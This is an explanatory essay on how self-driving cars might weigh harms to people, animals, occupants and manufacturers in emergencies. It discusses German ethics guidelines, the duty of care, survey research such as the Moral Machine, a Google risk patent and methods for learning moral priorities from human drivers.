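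Under a strict ranking, the car first compares the expected harm to people on each path, and considers the expected harm to animals only when the expected harm to people is equal. Suppose braking hard would save a dog but raise the expected harm to people by one millionth of an injury compared with braking gently. The car would then brake gently and kill the dog.

A computer that estimates risks to several decimal places will almost never find an exact tie in *P*, so it will almost never take the animals into account. The Ethics Commission's wording has the same problem, because it protects animals over property only when injury to people "can be ruled out". A car can hardly ever rule that out completely on a road with other traffic.

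The same reasoning would forbid most driving, since a slower car is usually safer for people and no amount of saved time could make up for the difference. The Ethics Commission clearly doesn't want this, because it accepts unavoidable residual risks if self-driving cars reduce harm overall. When discussing whether people may override the car, it also states, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." Its ranking seems to apply only to emergencies, but that limit doesn't resolve the case of the dog and the van, which is an emergency with a tiny risk to people.

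A designer might replace the strict ranking with a very large weight on human injury. If injuring a person counted a billion times as much as a sharp turn of the steering wheel, a one-in-a-million change in the estimated chance of injury would count as much as 1,000 sharp turns. Small errors in sensor data might then make the car steer violently. Gerdes and Thornton warn that such extreme weights can produce rapidly changing commands. They compare the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. They propose making collision avoidance an absolute constraint instead, but someone still has to decide how probable a collision must be before the constraint applies.

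If the car instead ignores any extra risk to people below ten in a million, it is allowed to brake hard for the dog with the van behind, because doing so adds a risk of only one in a million. In the original dog case, swerving adds a 10% risk to the pedestrian, so the car still has to brake in its lane.

A threshold needs careful wording, because comparing options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. Suppose gentle, medium and hard braking add risks to people of 0, 8 and 16 in a million, and harder braking improves the dog's chances. Comparing in pairs, the car ranks medium above gentle and hard above medium, because each step adds only 8 in a million, but it ranks gentle above hard, because 16 is over the threshold. The designer can avoid this by having the car compare every option with the safest one. Gentle and medium braking then pass, hard braking fails, and the car chooses medium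 because it is better for the dog than gentle.

Anyone who sets a threshold should admit that it also gives animals' lives some weight against people's safety. If cars accepted an extra risk of injury of just under ten in a million each time they saved a dog, saving 100,000 dogs would injure about one person. A strict ranking rules out this trade, although human drivers make it whenever they brake for an animal with another car behind them.

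Regulators may find it easier to state a threshold in physical terms. For example, engineers can translate the UN condition about unmanageable braking into a maximum deceleration for the vehicle behind and test that on a track, whereas nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million chance of injury in a particular emergency.

### What if every option harms a person?

Suppose the dog is instead a second pedestrian and the car will hit one of the two. Gerdes and Thornton's first law forbids both paths. They would let the planner break a law, at a high penalty, when it cannot obey them all, but both paths break the same law, so the ranking doesn't help. According to Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission, such decisions depend on the particular situation and cannot be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. That may be true, but the car will still take one of the two paths.

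The difficulty is greater when the car's options would harm different numbers of people. The Ethics Commission defends programming that minimises victims by comparing it to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will have an accident, the programming lowers everyone's risk, so it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. But the commission refuses to sacrifice one person to save several. It cites a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people treats them as mere instruments. The commission's members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and it can only reduce the number of deaths.

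Kirchmair finds this explanation confused. The two positions might fit together if "general programming" means measures such as harder braking, which can reduce the number of injuries without directing the car at someone who was safe. The vaccination argument is also weaker for a rule that protects the larger group. The Ethics Commission requires the programming to lower everyone's risk equally, but people who usually walk alone would gain less from such a rule than people who walk in groups.

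Kirchmair thinks the law should settle these cases and has been too reluctant to do so. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and this might include programming cars to save the larger number. German lawyers have discussed similar cases for over a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and will kill someone whether he goes straight ahead, left or right. But Kohler was asking whether to punish the driver afterwards. Kirchmair points out that excusing a person's split-second reaction is very different from deciding in advance how a machine should act.

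Kirchmair also appeals to surveys in which most people want cars to save the larger number. In a review of a later book by Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, Hölzer disputes one piece of this evidence. The book reports that 81.6% of participants in an experiment preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. According to Hölzer, the book appears to have reversed the figures, since 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% wanted to save more lives.

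Hölzer himself argues that the car should brake by default. Swerving adds uncertainty because other road users may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or meet a loose surface or a hidden obstacle. Current systems also can't always count the people in front of them, so the car may lack the information it needs to follow a rule to save the larger number. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student and states that the views are his own. A manufacturer would probably welcome a simple default that limits what it has to program.

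The case for braking is strongest when the car knows little about the alternative path. It is much weaker when the next lane is clearly empty, and the UN conditions would then let the car swerve. The choice is hard when the car has good evidence that swerving would hit one person and braking would hit five. Hölzer's default would then lead to more deaths, and its main defence would have to be the moral argument that the one person was safe until the car turned.

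### What do the words cover?

A rule that puts human life before property can fail because damage to property can also injure people. The Ethics Commission gives the examples of a car that damages a road tanker and causes an oil spill, or that cuts off a city's electricity, either of which might injure people far from the crash. Nobody has the knowledge a car would need to trace every indirect effect of property damage. The commission still kept the rule, because it offers the greatest potential to reduce harm in most cases and engineers can implement it.

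"Highly developed animals" presumably includes dogs, but it is less clear whether it includes hedgehogs and toads. It is also unclear who is "involved" in creating the risks of traffic. The term surely covers a person driving another car but not a pedestrian on the pavement. A robotaxi passenger is somewhere in between, because they ordered the journey but have no control over the car.

The German law gives human life the highest priority and makes other priorities depend on the importance of the interests at stake. Read literally, it also leaves unclear whether protecting a passenger from a bruise takes priority over protecting a dog. Under Rule 7 of the Ethics Commission it does, because the rule covers personal injury of any kind. The law's wording, as Kirchmair translates it, leaves more room for judgement. A court could use the commission's report to interpret the law, but a planner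 needs a definite instruction in advance.

### Following the duty of care

In an interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes proposes a way for cars to avoid choosing who lives. The proposal, which Gerdes developed with collaborators at Ford, relies on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. The car obeys traffic law except when it must break the law to avoid a collision. If another road user creates a danger, the car does everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without endangering anyone else.

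If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid the cyclist when there is no oncoming traffic. It must not swerve into an oncoming car whose driver is obeying the law, even if it calculates that the driver would suffer less than the cyclist. Gerdes doubts that a car could make that calculation reliably, and warns that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five could face significant liability.

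In the dog case, the car would brake because the pedestrian did nothing to cause the danger. It wouldn't need to compare the dog's life with the pedestrian's. The proposal also seems to handle tiny risks better than a strict ranking does. Reasonable care doesn't require removing every risk, and the driver of the van behind has a duty to leave enough room. Someone still has to decide what is reasonable, but Gerdes can point to more than a century of traffic law, appeal decisions and jury instructions.

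Gerdes has become stricter about traffic law. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton observed that people treat many traffic laws as guidelines, and suggested that cars should weigh those laws against goals such as keeping traffic moving. In the 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes said that a car should break the law only to avoid a collision, not to keep up with other drivers who are speeding.

The proposal works best when somebody is at fault. Gerdes acknowledges that collisions can also result from a mechanical failure, a falling tree or a sinkhole. If the car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two pedestrians who are both obeying the law, it has the same duty to each, and the proposal gives no reason to hit one rather than the other.

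Distributing harm by fault can also be harsh. A four-year-old who runs into the road has broken a traffic rule but hardly deserves to bear the danger. The car would still try to avoid the child, but it couldn't endanger a law-abiding adult to do so. Hölzer likewise thinks it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of people whose unlawful actions caused the danger. In the experiment whose figures Hölzer corrected, only a small majority of participants (53.1%) preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules even when they could choose equal treatment.

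The ban on involving anyone else also needs a limit. Taken literally, it might stop the car from scraping an empty parked vehicle to save the child, because the vehicle's owner did nothing wrong. Nearly everyone would think the car should scrape it. Rule 7 of the German guidelines ranks people above property, which is the right answer in this case, so the duty of care probably needs the same ranking.

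### Should people write moral rules for machines at all?

The main philosophical argument for top-down design is that people can predict a car's decisions and examine how it reached them. If they know the rule and the car applies it correctly, they can predict what the car will do in untested situations. After a crash, an investigator could check which rule the planner applied and whether it applied the rule correctly. This is harder with software that keeps changing its own decision procedure as it learns.

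Both advantages come in degrees. If a procedure gives the result its designers intended only half the time, knowing their moral theory is little help in predicting what the car will do. A written procedure can also be too long for anyone to follow in full, although investigators would still be better off with it than with one that nobody wrote. The rules also act on the perception software's output, so an investigator may understand the rule about dogs and still not know why the software labelled a child as a dog.

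One objection is that people don't agree on the correct moral theory. A defender can reply that designers need only principles that people find acceptable, even if no one can prove them true. Kirchmair expects hardly anyone to reject the rule that puts people above animals and property. When accepted principles conflict, designers could follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that some duties usually outweigh others. For instance, the duty not to harm someone usually outweighs the duty to help someone. Designers would have to set these weights by intuition, but people do the same when their own duties conflict.

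Another objection is that no computer could work out all the consequences of an action. A machine can instead follow a simpler procedure that usually gives the right result, just as a person who wants to do the most good may do better by keeping promises than by constantly calculating. Gerdes and Thornton simplify in this way when they replace "harm" with "collision", which makes the rule easier for a car to apply but leads to some bad results.

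The more fundamental "technical manual objection" draws on the work of the philosopher Julia Annas. A person can follow a computer manual without any wisdom, and top-down design seems to treat ethics the same way. Yet a doctor deciding which patient to treat first needs experience and a sense of what matters in the particular case. If no set of instructions could capture that judgement, a machine that follows instructions will sometimes go badly wrong.

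One can accept much of this and still make a modest defence of top-down design, in which written rules cover cases where the right answers are fairly uncontroversial and people make the difficult decisions. A rule could tell the car to spare a pedestrian at the expense of a dog, for example, but choosing between one person and five is probably a decision for people.

Leaving the hard cases to people is difficult with cars, though. Hölzer notes that asking a person to take over moments before a collision serves no meaningful purpose. People therefore have to decide these cases in advance, either by choosing a default such as braking or by keeping the car off roads where they are likely. Rule 5 of the German guidelines already suggests limiting where cars operate, which fits the modest defence better than a longer list of rules would.

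A related worry is that a machine can't act for the right reasons. Reasons may matter when people choose a friend or judge someone's character, but a pedestrian mainly needs the car to stop reliably, whether or not it understands why.

People can also write a procedure in their own favour. A manufacturer could publish the principle that its cars minimise harm to people, then set the severity scores so that injuries to its customers count for more. No one could detect this from the published principle alone.

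## What happens when the occupants, the manufacturer or the car come first?

A car can favour its occupants, its manufacturer or itself, and these priorities often conflict. An airbag protects the occupant but adds to the repair bill. A settlement spares the company a trial but doesn't undo the victim's injuries.

Suppose a robotaxi is about to hit a pedestrian and can avoid it only by turning into a ditch. Hitting the pedestrian would certainly kill them but do only $5,000 of damage to the car. The ditch would wreck the car, which is worth $50,000, and would have a 10% chance of killing the passenger. The company owns the car and pays $3 million for any death. With these invented figures:

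- A car that puts its passenger first hits the pedestrian.
- A car that puts itself first also hits the pedestrian, because $5,000 is less than $50,000.
- A company-first car takes the ditch, at an expected cost of $50,000 + 10% × $3 million = $350,000, because hitting the pedestrian would cost $3,005,000.

The company-first car therefore endangers its own customer to protect a stranger. If the payout for the pedestrian were only $200,000, it would hit the pedestrian instead. If the ditch were harmless to the passenger, an occupant-first rule would allow either choice, but a car programmed to protect itself first would still hit the pedestrian, much as the car that minimised repair costs swerved in the dog case.

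### Which cars would people buy?

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect occupants first if buyers want that. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of US residents, run in 2015 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Survey | Participants | Main result |
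|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | The median likelihood of buying, out of 100, was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative |
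| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, a car that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint, even when a car could save ten people |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without government regulation of these choices and 21 with it |

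Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants wanted other people's cars to minimise casualties but preferred to ride in cars that protected them. The researchers describe this as a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off.

The purchase questions were rather leading, though. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which reuses the third survey to test language models, reproduces a version in which 20 pedestrians appear on a bridge and the car can either kill them or plunge into the river, killing "you and your family member". Someone who has just imagined drowning with a relative may not want a car that would do this, but a real buyer would be comparing very small differences in risk. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out uncertainty and that attitudes to such a new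 issue might change.

Preferences also depend on who else is in the car. In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised casualties. The paper adds that cars carry well under 1.5 people on average, so most carry only one.

A commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the surveys should have asked people how willing they were to buy each car and how willing they were for others to buy it. The fourth survey partly answers this objection, because participants gave the same car fewer points as one to buy themselves than as one for other people.

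Later studies confirm that people's answers depend on where they imagine themselves. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), Mayer, Bell and Buchner randomly assigned 1,390 people in four experiments to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had to hit either an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or whoever was on the road. In all four, "pedestrians" were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers and "passengers" were the least.

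Even so, most of the "passengers" in the first two experiments accepted their own death when it would save several pedestrians. A fifth experiment found no sign that people had chosen self-sacrifice merely to look good. It used indirect questions, which conceal each person's answer but let researchers estimate the group's preferences. But Mayer and colleagues asked how the car should act, not which car people would buy, so their results are compatible with the social dilemma.

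In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) also report that people were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, though the risk of injury affected their choices.

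The dilemma may weaken further when the risks are small. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany positioned a self-driving car between two other road users. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and driving exactly in the middle made a collision least likely. Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants understood that the middle was safest for them.

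The sacrifice was small, however. Each increase of one in the ratio of people on the two sides moved the car by about 1.6 of the 99 available steps when participants imagined themselves inside and about 2.2 when the car was empty, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may be willing to accept a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect others, even if they would refuse to buy a car that might deliberately kill them.

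The wording of the choice also affects people's answers. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023), 41.5% of 460 participants in China said they would buy a car that sacrificed pedestrians to save its owner, and 44.1% said they would buy one that saved the greater number. But 77.4% said they would buy what Sui calls a hybrid, which saves the owner when the choice is between the owner and pedestrians, and saves the greater number when only pedestrians are at risk.

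Whenever the owner is in danger, the hybrid acts just like the unpopular owner-first car. Perhaps people wanted an occupant-first car as long as it also gave some weight to everyone else. The order may also have mattered, since every participant saw the hybrid last.

### What did Mercedes promise?

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, seemed to promise a car that would put its occupants first. According to the journalist Michael Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, von Hugo told him at the Paris motor show that if a car could certainly save one person, it should "Save the one in the car." He argued that a company that sacrificed the car couldn't know what would happen next to the people outside, "So you save the ones you know you can save".

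Taylor also wrote about the interview for *Car and Driver*. In that article, which WGBH (2016) quoted, Taylor summarised the position as being that all of the company's future cars at the two highest levels of automation would prioritise their occupants. Von Hugo's quoted words were narrower. They concerned cases where the car could be sure of preventing only one death.

Mercedes soon disowned the interview. According to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, its parent company, Daimler, said *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Daimler said it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, that German law didn't permit choosing one person over another, and that programmers had no right to weigh the value of lives. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of an error. Morris (2016), which had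 reported von Hugo's reasoning in *Fortune*, was updated to include the company's denial.

The claim of misquotation is hard to judge without a transcript. But the quoted argument is about uncertainty, and it doesn't support a general occupant-first rule. Suppose staying on course has a 90% chance of saving the one occupant but kills ten pedestrians, while swerving kills the occupant and gives each pedestrian some chance of survival. Swerving saves more lives on average if that chance is above 9%. The car would have to be very uncertain about saving the pedestrians before it made sense to save only the occupant.

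Jalopnik thought the company couldn't win. An expensive car that ran over poorer people to save its owner would sound monstrous, but few people would buy a car that might kill them for a stranger. Von Hugo and Daimler both preferred to talk about prevention. Von Hugo told Taylor that 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of these situations. That may well be the best use of engineers' time, but it doesn't settle what the car does when prevention fails.

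### How do costs affect design?

A manufacturer's costs can influence the car even without an explicit company-first rule. Suppose a sensor that detects cyclists sooner would cost $100 per car, or $10 million for a fleet of 100,000 cars, and would prevent two deaths. A company that compared only this cost with its payouts would reject the sensor if it paid $3 million per death and fit it if it paid $6 million, although the cyclists' lives would be worth the same in both cases.

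Liability law can make cars safer by making the manufacturer pay for a victim's losses. Taylor reported that Volvo and Audi had said they would take full responsibility for collisions their self-driving cars caused. InsideHook's *One Automaker Is Finally Accepting Responsibility for Its Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a similar commitment by Mercedes for Drive Pilot, which drives the car while a person remains ready to take over. Insurance can weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make its software safer if the premium stays the same afterward. Adjusting the premium to the software's record would restore some of that incentive.

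But payouts are an uneven measure of harm. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs*, by Hazel Si Min Lim and Araz Taeihagh, points out that US damages can depend on the income that a victim's dependants lose. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its liability constant could make its cars drive more carefully in richer districts. If the average payout for a death were $4 million in one district and $1 million in another, the company would expect to pay the same total in each even if four times as many people died in the poorer one. A planner that multiplied probabilities by payouts and minimised the total could produce this bias without being programmed to treat poor people differently.

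Cost and safety sometimes lead to the same choice. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues propose concentrating a car's laser scans where missing something would be most serious. They prioritize pedestrian crossings because missing a pedestrian has much greater financial consequences than missing a distant vehicle. A designer who put lives first would also prioritize crossings. But the two priorities could later conflict, for example if a court limited payouts to pedestrians.

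Sales also create a bias towards the car's buyer. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* argues that private buyers may expect their cars to put them first, while passengers in publicly owned vehicles may not get the same protection. Since people who can afford a private self-driving car tend to be richer, risk would move from richer people to poorer ones. Companies' incentives also depend on their business models. A manufacturer may measure success by cars sold, and a robotaxi operator by journeys completed. An operator that owns its fleet also pays for repairs, so it has more reason to protect the car.

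Publicity may discourage companies from writing any rule. After the reaction to von Hugo's interview, a manufacturer could reasonably fear that a written occupant-first rule would end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. A learned tendency to protect occupants would be easier to deny, even if it caused the same injuries.

### What do the numbers in Google's patent mean?

In 2012, Google applied for a patent that describes a car putting numbers on risk. The patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), gives the example of a car waiting behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car must decide whether to change lanes for a better view, and it first calculates the expected harm of doing so.

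| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
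| The lane change interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

If the car isn't planning to turn right, the penalties for changing lanes total 8. The change would raise its chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, which is worth 30 points in the example. The net score of 22 is above the required 10, so the car changes lanes. If it is planning to turn right, the penalties total 58 and it stays in its lane.

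These numbers don't describe an occupant-first car, because they rate hitting a pedestrian as five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, although the example doesn't specify how badly anyone would be hurt. They don't establish a life-first rule either, because the severities could stand for injuries, payouts, bad publicity or a mixture of these. Krügel and Uhl observe that the question of who sets the severities, and how, remains open. The table has no entry for animals.

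The numbers would also make poor rules for a real car. The severity of hitting a pedestrian, 100,000, is only 2,000 times the penalty for interfering with the turn, so the car would accept up to a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to keep its route. A driver who took that risk twice a day would hit someone about once every three years.

Teller and Lombrozo state that the details are illustrative. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, received another patent with the same title in 2022. The patents show that engineers at these companies considered weighing expected harm, but they aren't evidence that any car on the road uses these weights, because a patent protects a method whether or not anyone uses it.

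### Is there a good case for protecting occupants first?

One argument is that a company that invites people to trust it with their lives seems to owe them more than it owes strangers. This is plausible as a reason for seat belts, airbags and careful driving, but much less plausible as permission to injure someone else. A taxi driver who has promised a passenger a safe journey may not drive onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian to keep that promise.

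The duty is more persuasive when the pedestrian is already in the car's path and the only alternative is to drive off a cliff. Many people would hesitate to require a human driver to do that. But the passenger, unlike the pedestrian, chose the journey and benefits from it. In Mayer and colleagues' third experiment, most participants preferred to sacrifice one passenger rather than one pedestrian. A close replication found the same preference, except among participants who imagined being the passenger.

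Another argument is that occupant-first cars would be more predictable. The car has data on who is inside and can estimate how well its structure will protect them, but its estimates about people outside may be wrong. Other road users might also find it easier to anticipate a car that never sacrifices its passengers.

Braking in the lane is at least as predictable, though, and it doesn't require an occupant-first rule. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes an experiment in which people preferred an emergency stop in the lane as the default, whether or not it produced the best outcome. Knowing more about the occupants can also be a reason not to protect them first. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car should hit a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive a crash than the motorcyclist is. If the car can reliably predict that its belts and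 airbags will work, that is a reason for it to hit the wall.

The adoption argument is more serious, because it appeals to saving lives overall. It has four premises:

1. Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.
2. More people will use them if they protect occupants first.
3. The lives saved by wider use outnumber those lost to the occupant-first rule.
4. No fairer policy would achieve similar use.

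The third premise is easy to satisfy if the first two are true. Suppose life-first cars prevent 50% of deaths on the journeys they take over from human drivers, and occupant-first cars prevent 49%. If life-first cars made 20% of all journeys, they would prevent 10% of deaths. Occupant-first cars would do better once they made more than about 20.4% of journeys. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimise casualties might cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying a safer technology.

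Whether the first premise holds depends on the cars and roads in question. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Hölzer is more cautious, because these cars will share the road with human drivers for decades, and a human driver with good assistance technology might be at least as safe as full automation.

The second premise seems the weakest. It rests mainly on what people said they would buy in 2015, and in Sui's survey the car that simply put its owner first was no more popular than the one that saved more people. Many people's first self-driving car will also be a taxi, which they can try without choosing its moral settings or spending much money.

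The second and third premises are also in tension. The third is most convincing when dilemmas are so rare that the occupant-first rule causes few extra deaths. But if dilemmas are that rare, a buyer takes on almost no extra risk by choosing a life-first car. People might still refuse, since rare and dramatic cases attract attention, but explaining the actual risk might persuade some of them. This matters for the fourth premise too, because a government could try explaining the risk, paying for safer cars or favouring them in taxi licences before it accepted a rule that gave pedestrians less protection.

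### Who would be worse off?

The adoption argument is based on total deaths, which can fall even as risk shifts from occupants to other road users. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city, half of them occupants and half pedestrians and cyclists. Occupant-first cars might reduce occupant deaths to 15 but raise the others to 60. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but walking and cycling would be more dangerous. Hölzer warns about this kind of shift. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of more than 1,200 people in Pittsburgh, notes that pedestrians and cyclists are especially at risk because they have no physical protection.

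A car can transfer risk to others without facing a choice between lives. Krügel and Uhl describe another Google patent in which a car passing between a truck and a small car could move away from the truck and closer to the small car. This makes its own occupants safer and the people in the small car slightly less safe. The patent also allows the car to leave more room for vulnerable road users, so the same mechanism could protect a cyclist. One such manoeuvre hardly matters, but a large fleet would repeat it millions of times.

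Cars that put their occupants first could even leave those occupants less safe. Suppose two cars meet where a fallen branch has narrowed the road. Each can brake, or crowd the other car to get past. The table gives invented chances, per million such meetings, of serious injury to the people in car A.

| | Car B brakes | Car B crowds |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A brakes** | 2 | 5 |
| **Car A crowds** | 1 | 4 |

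Whatever car B does, crowding is safer for the people in car A, and vice versa. Two occupant-first cars will both crowd, so their occupants each face a risk of 4 instead of the 2 they would face if both braked. A manufacturer that programmed only its own cars to brake would leave its customers with a risk of 5, so it has little reason to change alone. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* adds that cars from different manufacturers may misjudge one another if each company chooses its own driving style.

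A common rule would solve this problem for the two cars, and manufacturers might welcome one because it would protect all their customers. Pedestrians have less to offer in such a bargain. If both cars could avoid each other by driving partly on the pavement, an agreement that considered only occupants would require them to do so.

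## Can a car learn its moral priorities from people?

A car can learn a lot from people about ordinary driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, but recordings of their driving contain too few emergencies for it to learn much about whom to hit in one. Researchers have therefore studied these choices in surveys and driving simulators. Participants consistently put people above animals, but they also showed preferences that the German rules forbid a car to act on.

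| Method | What the data contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded driving | What the sensors detected and what the driver did | Nearly all crashes, and the driver's reasons |
| Inferring goals from driving | The same recordings, compared with paths the driver could have taken | Trade-offs that no recorded driver faced |
| Fitting a model to stated judgments | Choices between described outcomes | Real consequences and, usually, probabilities |

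### Imitating recorded driving

In imitation learning, a developer records what a car's sensors detect at each moment and what the driver does next. A neural network takes the sensor data and produces a steering angle and a pedal position. The developer trains the network to reduce the average difference between its output and the driver's. If the drivers brake for dogs and don't swerve towards people, the network may learn to do the same.

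When a network is trained to match human drivers on average, rare events have little influence on what it learns. Suppose one recorded moment in a million involves a dog in the lane and a pedestrian beside it. A network that gets all of those moments wrong and everything else right still matches the drivers 99.9999% of the time. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that crashes are so rare in training data that a car may not learn how to respond to them, even when there is an objectively correct response.

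Averaging also causes trouble when drivers disagree. If half of them steer left around a dog and half steer right, a network that minimises the average squared error will steer straight into the dog. Small mistakes can also accumulate. A car that drifts towards the kerb may reach a position that careful drivers never got into, where it has no example to copy.

LaCroix mentions a 2017 system that copies drivers using generative adversarial networks. One network drives while another classifies the driving as human or machine, and the first improves until the second can't tell them apart. This practice can help a car recover from drifting. But the car is still trained to match the recorded drivers, who hardly ever crashed.

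Any crash recordings a developer added to the training data would contain more mistakes than moral choices, because drivers who hit someone have usually noticed the danger too late.

### Inferring the goals behind driving

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A common version works as follows:

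1. The developer lists features of a path that might matter to drivers, such as time lost, hard braking and distance from other road users.
2. Each path gets a score, *R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is a feature and each *w* is its unknown weight.
3. The developer assumes that drivers usually choose high-scoring paths but sometimes don't. Typically, the probability of a path is proportional to *e* to the power of *R*.
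4. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

The trajectory planner can then use those weights in its own cost function. Suppose drivers regularly lose three seconds behind a cyclist to pass with an extra metre of room. The computer will infer that the extra metre is worth more to them than the three seconds. Because the car has learned a trade-off rather than a movement, it can apply that trade-off on roads where nobody recorded any driving.

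In the dog case, though, the recordings probably lack the trade-offs the car needs to learn. If drivers brake hard for dogs on empty roads, they consider sparing a dog worth a hard stop, but the recordings are consistent with any weight for a pedestrian. Even the dog's weight is unclear, because drivers who brake for an animal such as a deer may be protecting the deer, themselves or the car, and these motives would lead to different choices if the animal were a duck.

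Ordinary driving is full of small moral choices, since every overtaking manoeuvre puts somebody at slight risk. But these choices reveal drivers' moral priorities only if drivers know the risks they are taking. Suppose a driver speeds to save two minutes, adding a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. If the driver knew the risk, the choice would imply that they value a life at 20 million minutes, or about 38 years, of saved driving time. More likely, the driver underestimated the risk or never thought about it. An algorithm that ignored this possibility would wrongly treat carelessness as evidence of a low regard for human life.

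### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of stated judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor chooses which group dies. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and may include a dog or a cat. Each session has 13 dilemmas, with one random and two each about species, group size, age, gender, fitness and social status.

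The main results, published in 2018, drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers measured each preference by how much a characteristic changed the probability of being spared, averaged over the other features of the scenarios. The preference for humans over pets was the strongest of nine, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. Preferences for saving more lives and saving the young came next. The weaker preferences were for people who obeyed the law, people of high social status, people of healthy weight, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course.

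The researchers also sorted countries into three clusters. People in the Western cluster had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. Those in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Those in the Eastern cluster, which was mostly Asian, cared less about saving the young and more about saving people who obeyed the law.

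All three clusters put humans above pets, so a car trained on any of them should hit a dog rather than a person if whichever it hit would certainly die. Cars trained on different clusters might respond differently to a child who runs across the road against a red light, because both of the Eastern cluster's differences from the others count against the child.

The participants were people who happened to visit a website, and LaCroix notes that such data overrepresent countries with easy internet access. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether people took such a game-like survey seriously, and what happened when they got bored. Random clicking would mostly make the measured preferences look weaker than they are. Visitors who deliberately picked the most outrageous outcome would be a worse problem, because they would skew the results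 in a particular direction.

### Turning judgments into votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data to build a system that could make moral choices for a car. They had 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. The system works in four steps.

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many dogs, girls or elderly men would die and whether they were crossing legally.
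2. A computer learns a set of weights for each voter. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by the voter's weights.
3. The system averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores its options with the average weights and chooses the highest. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle the matter.

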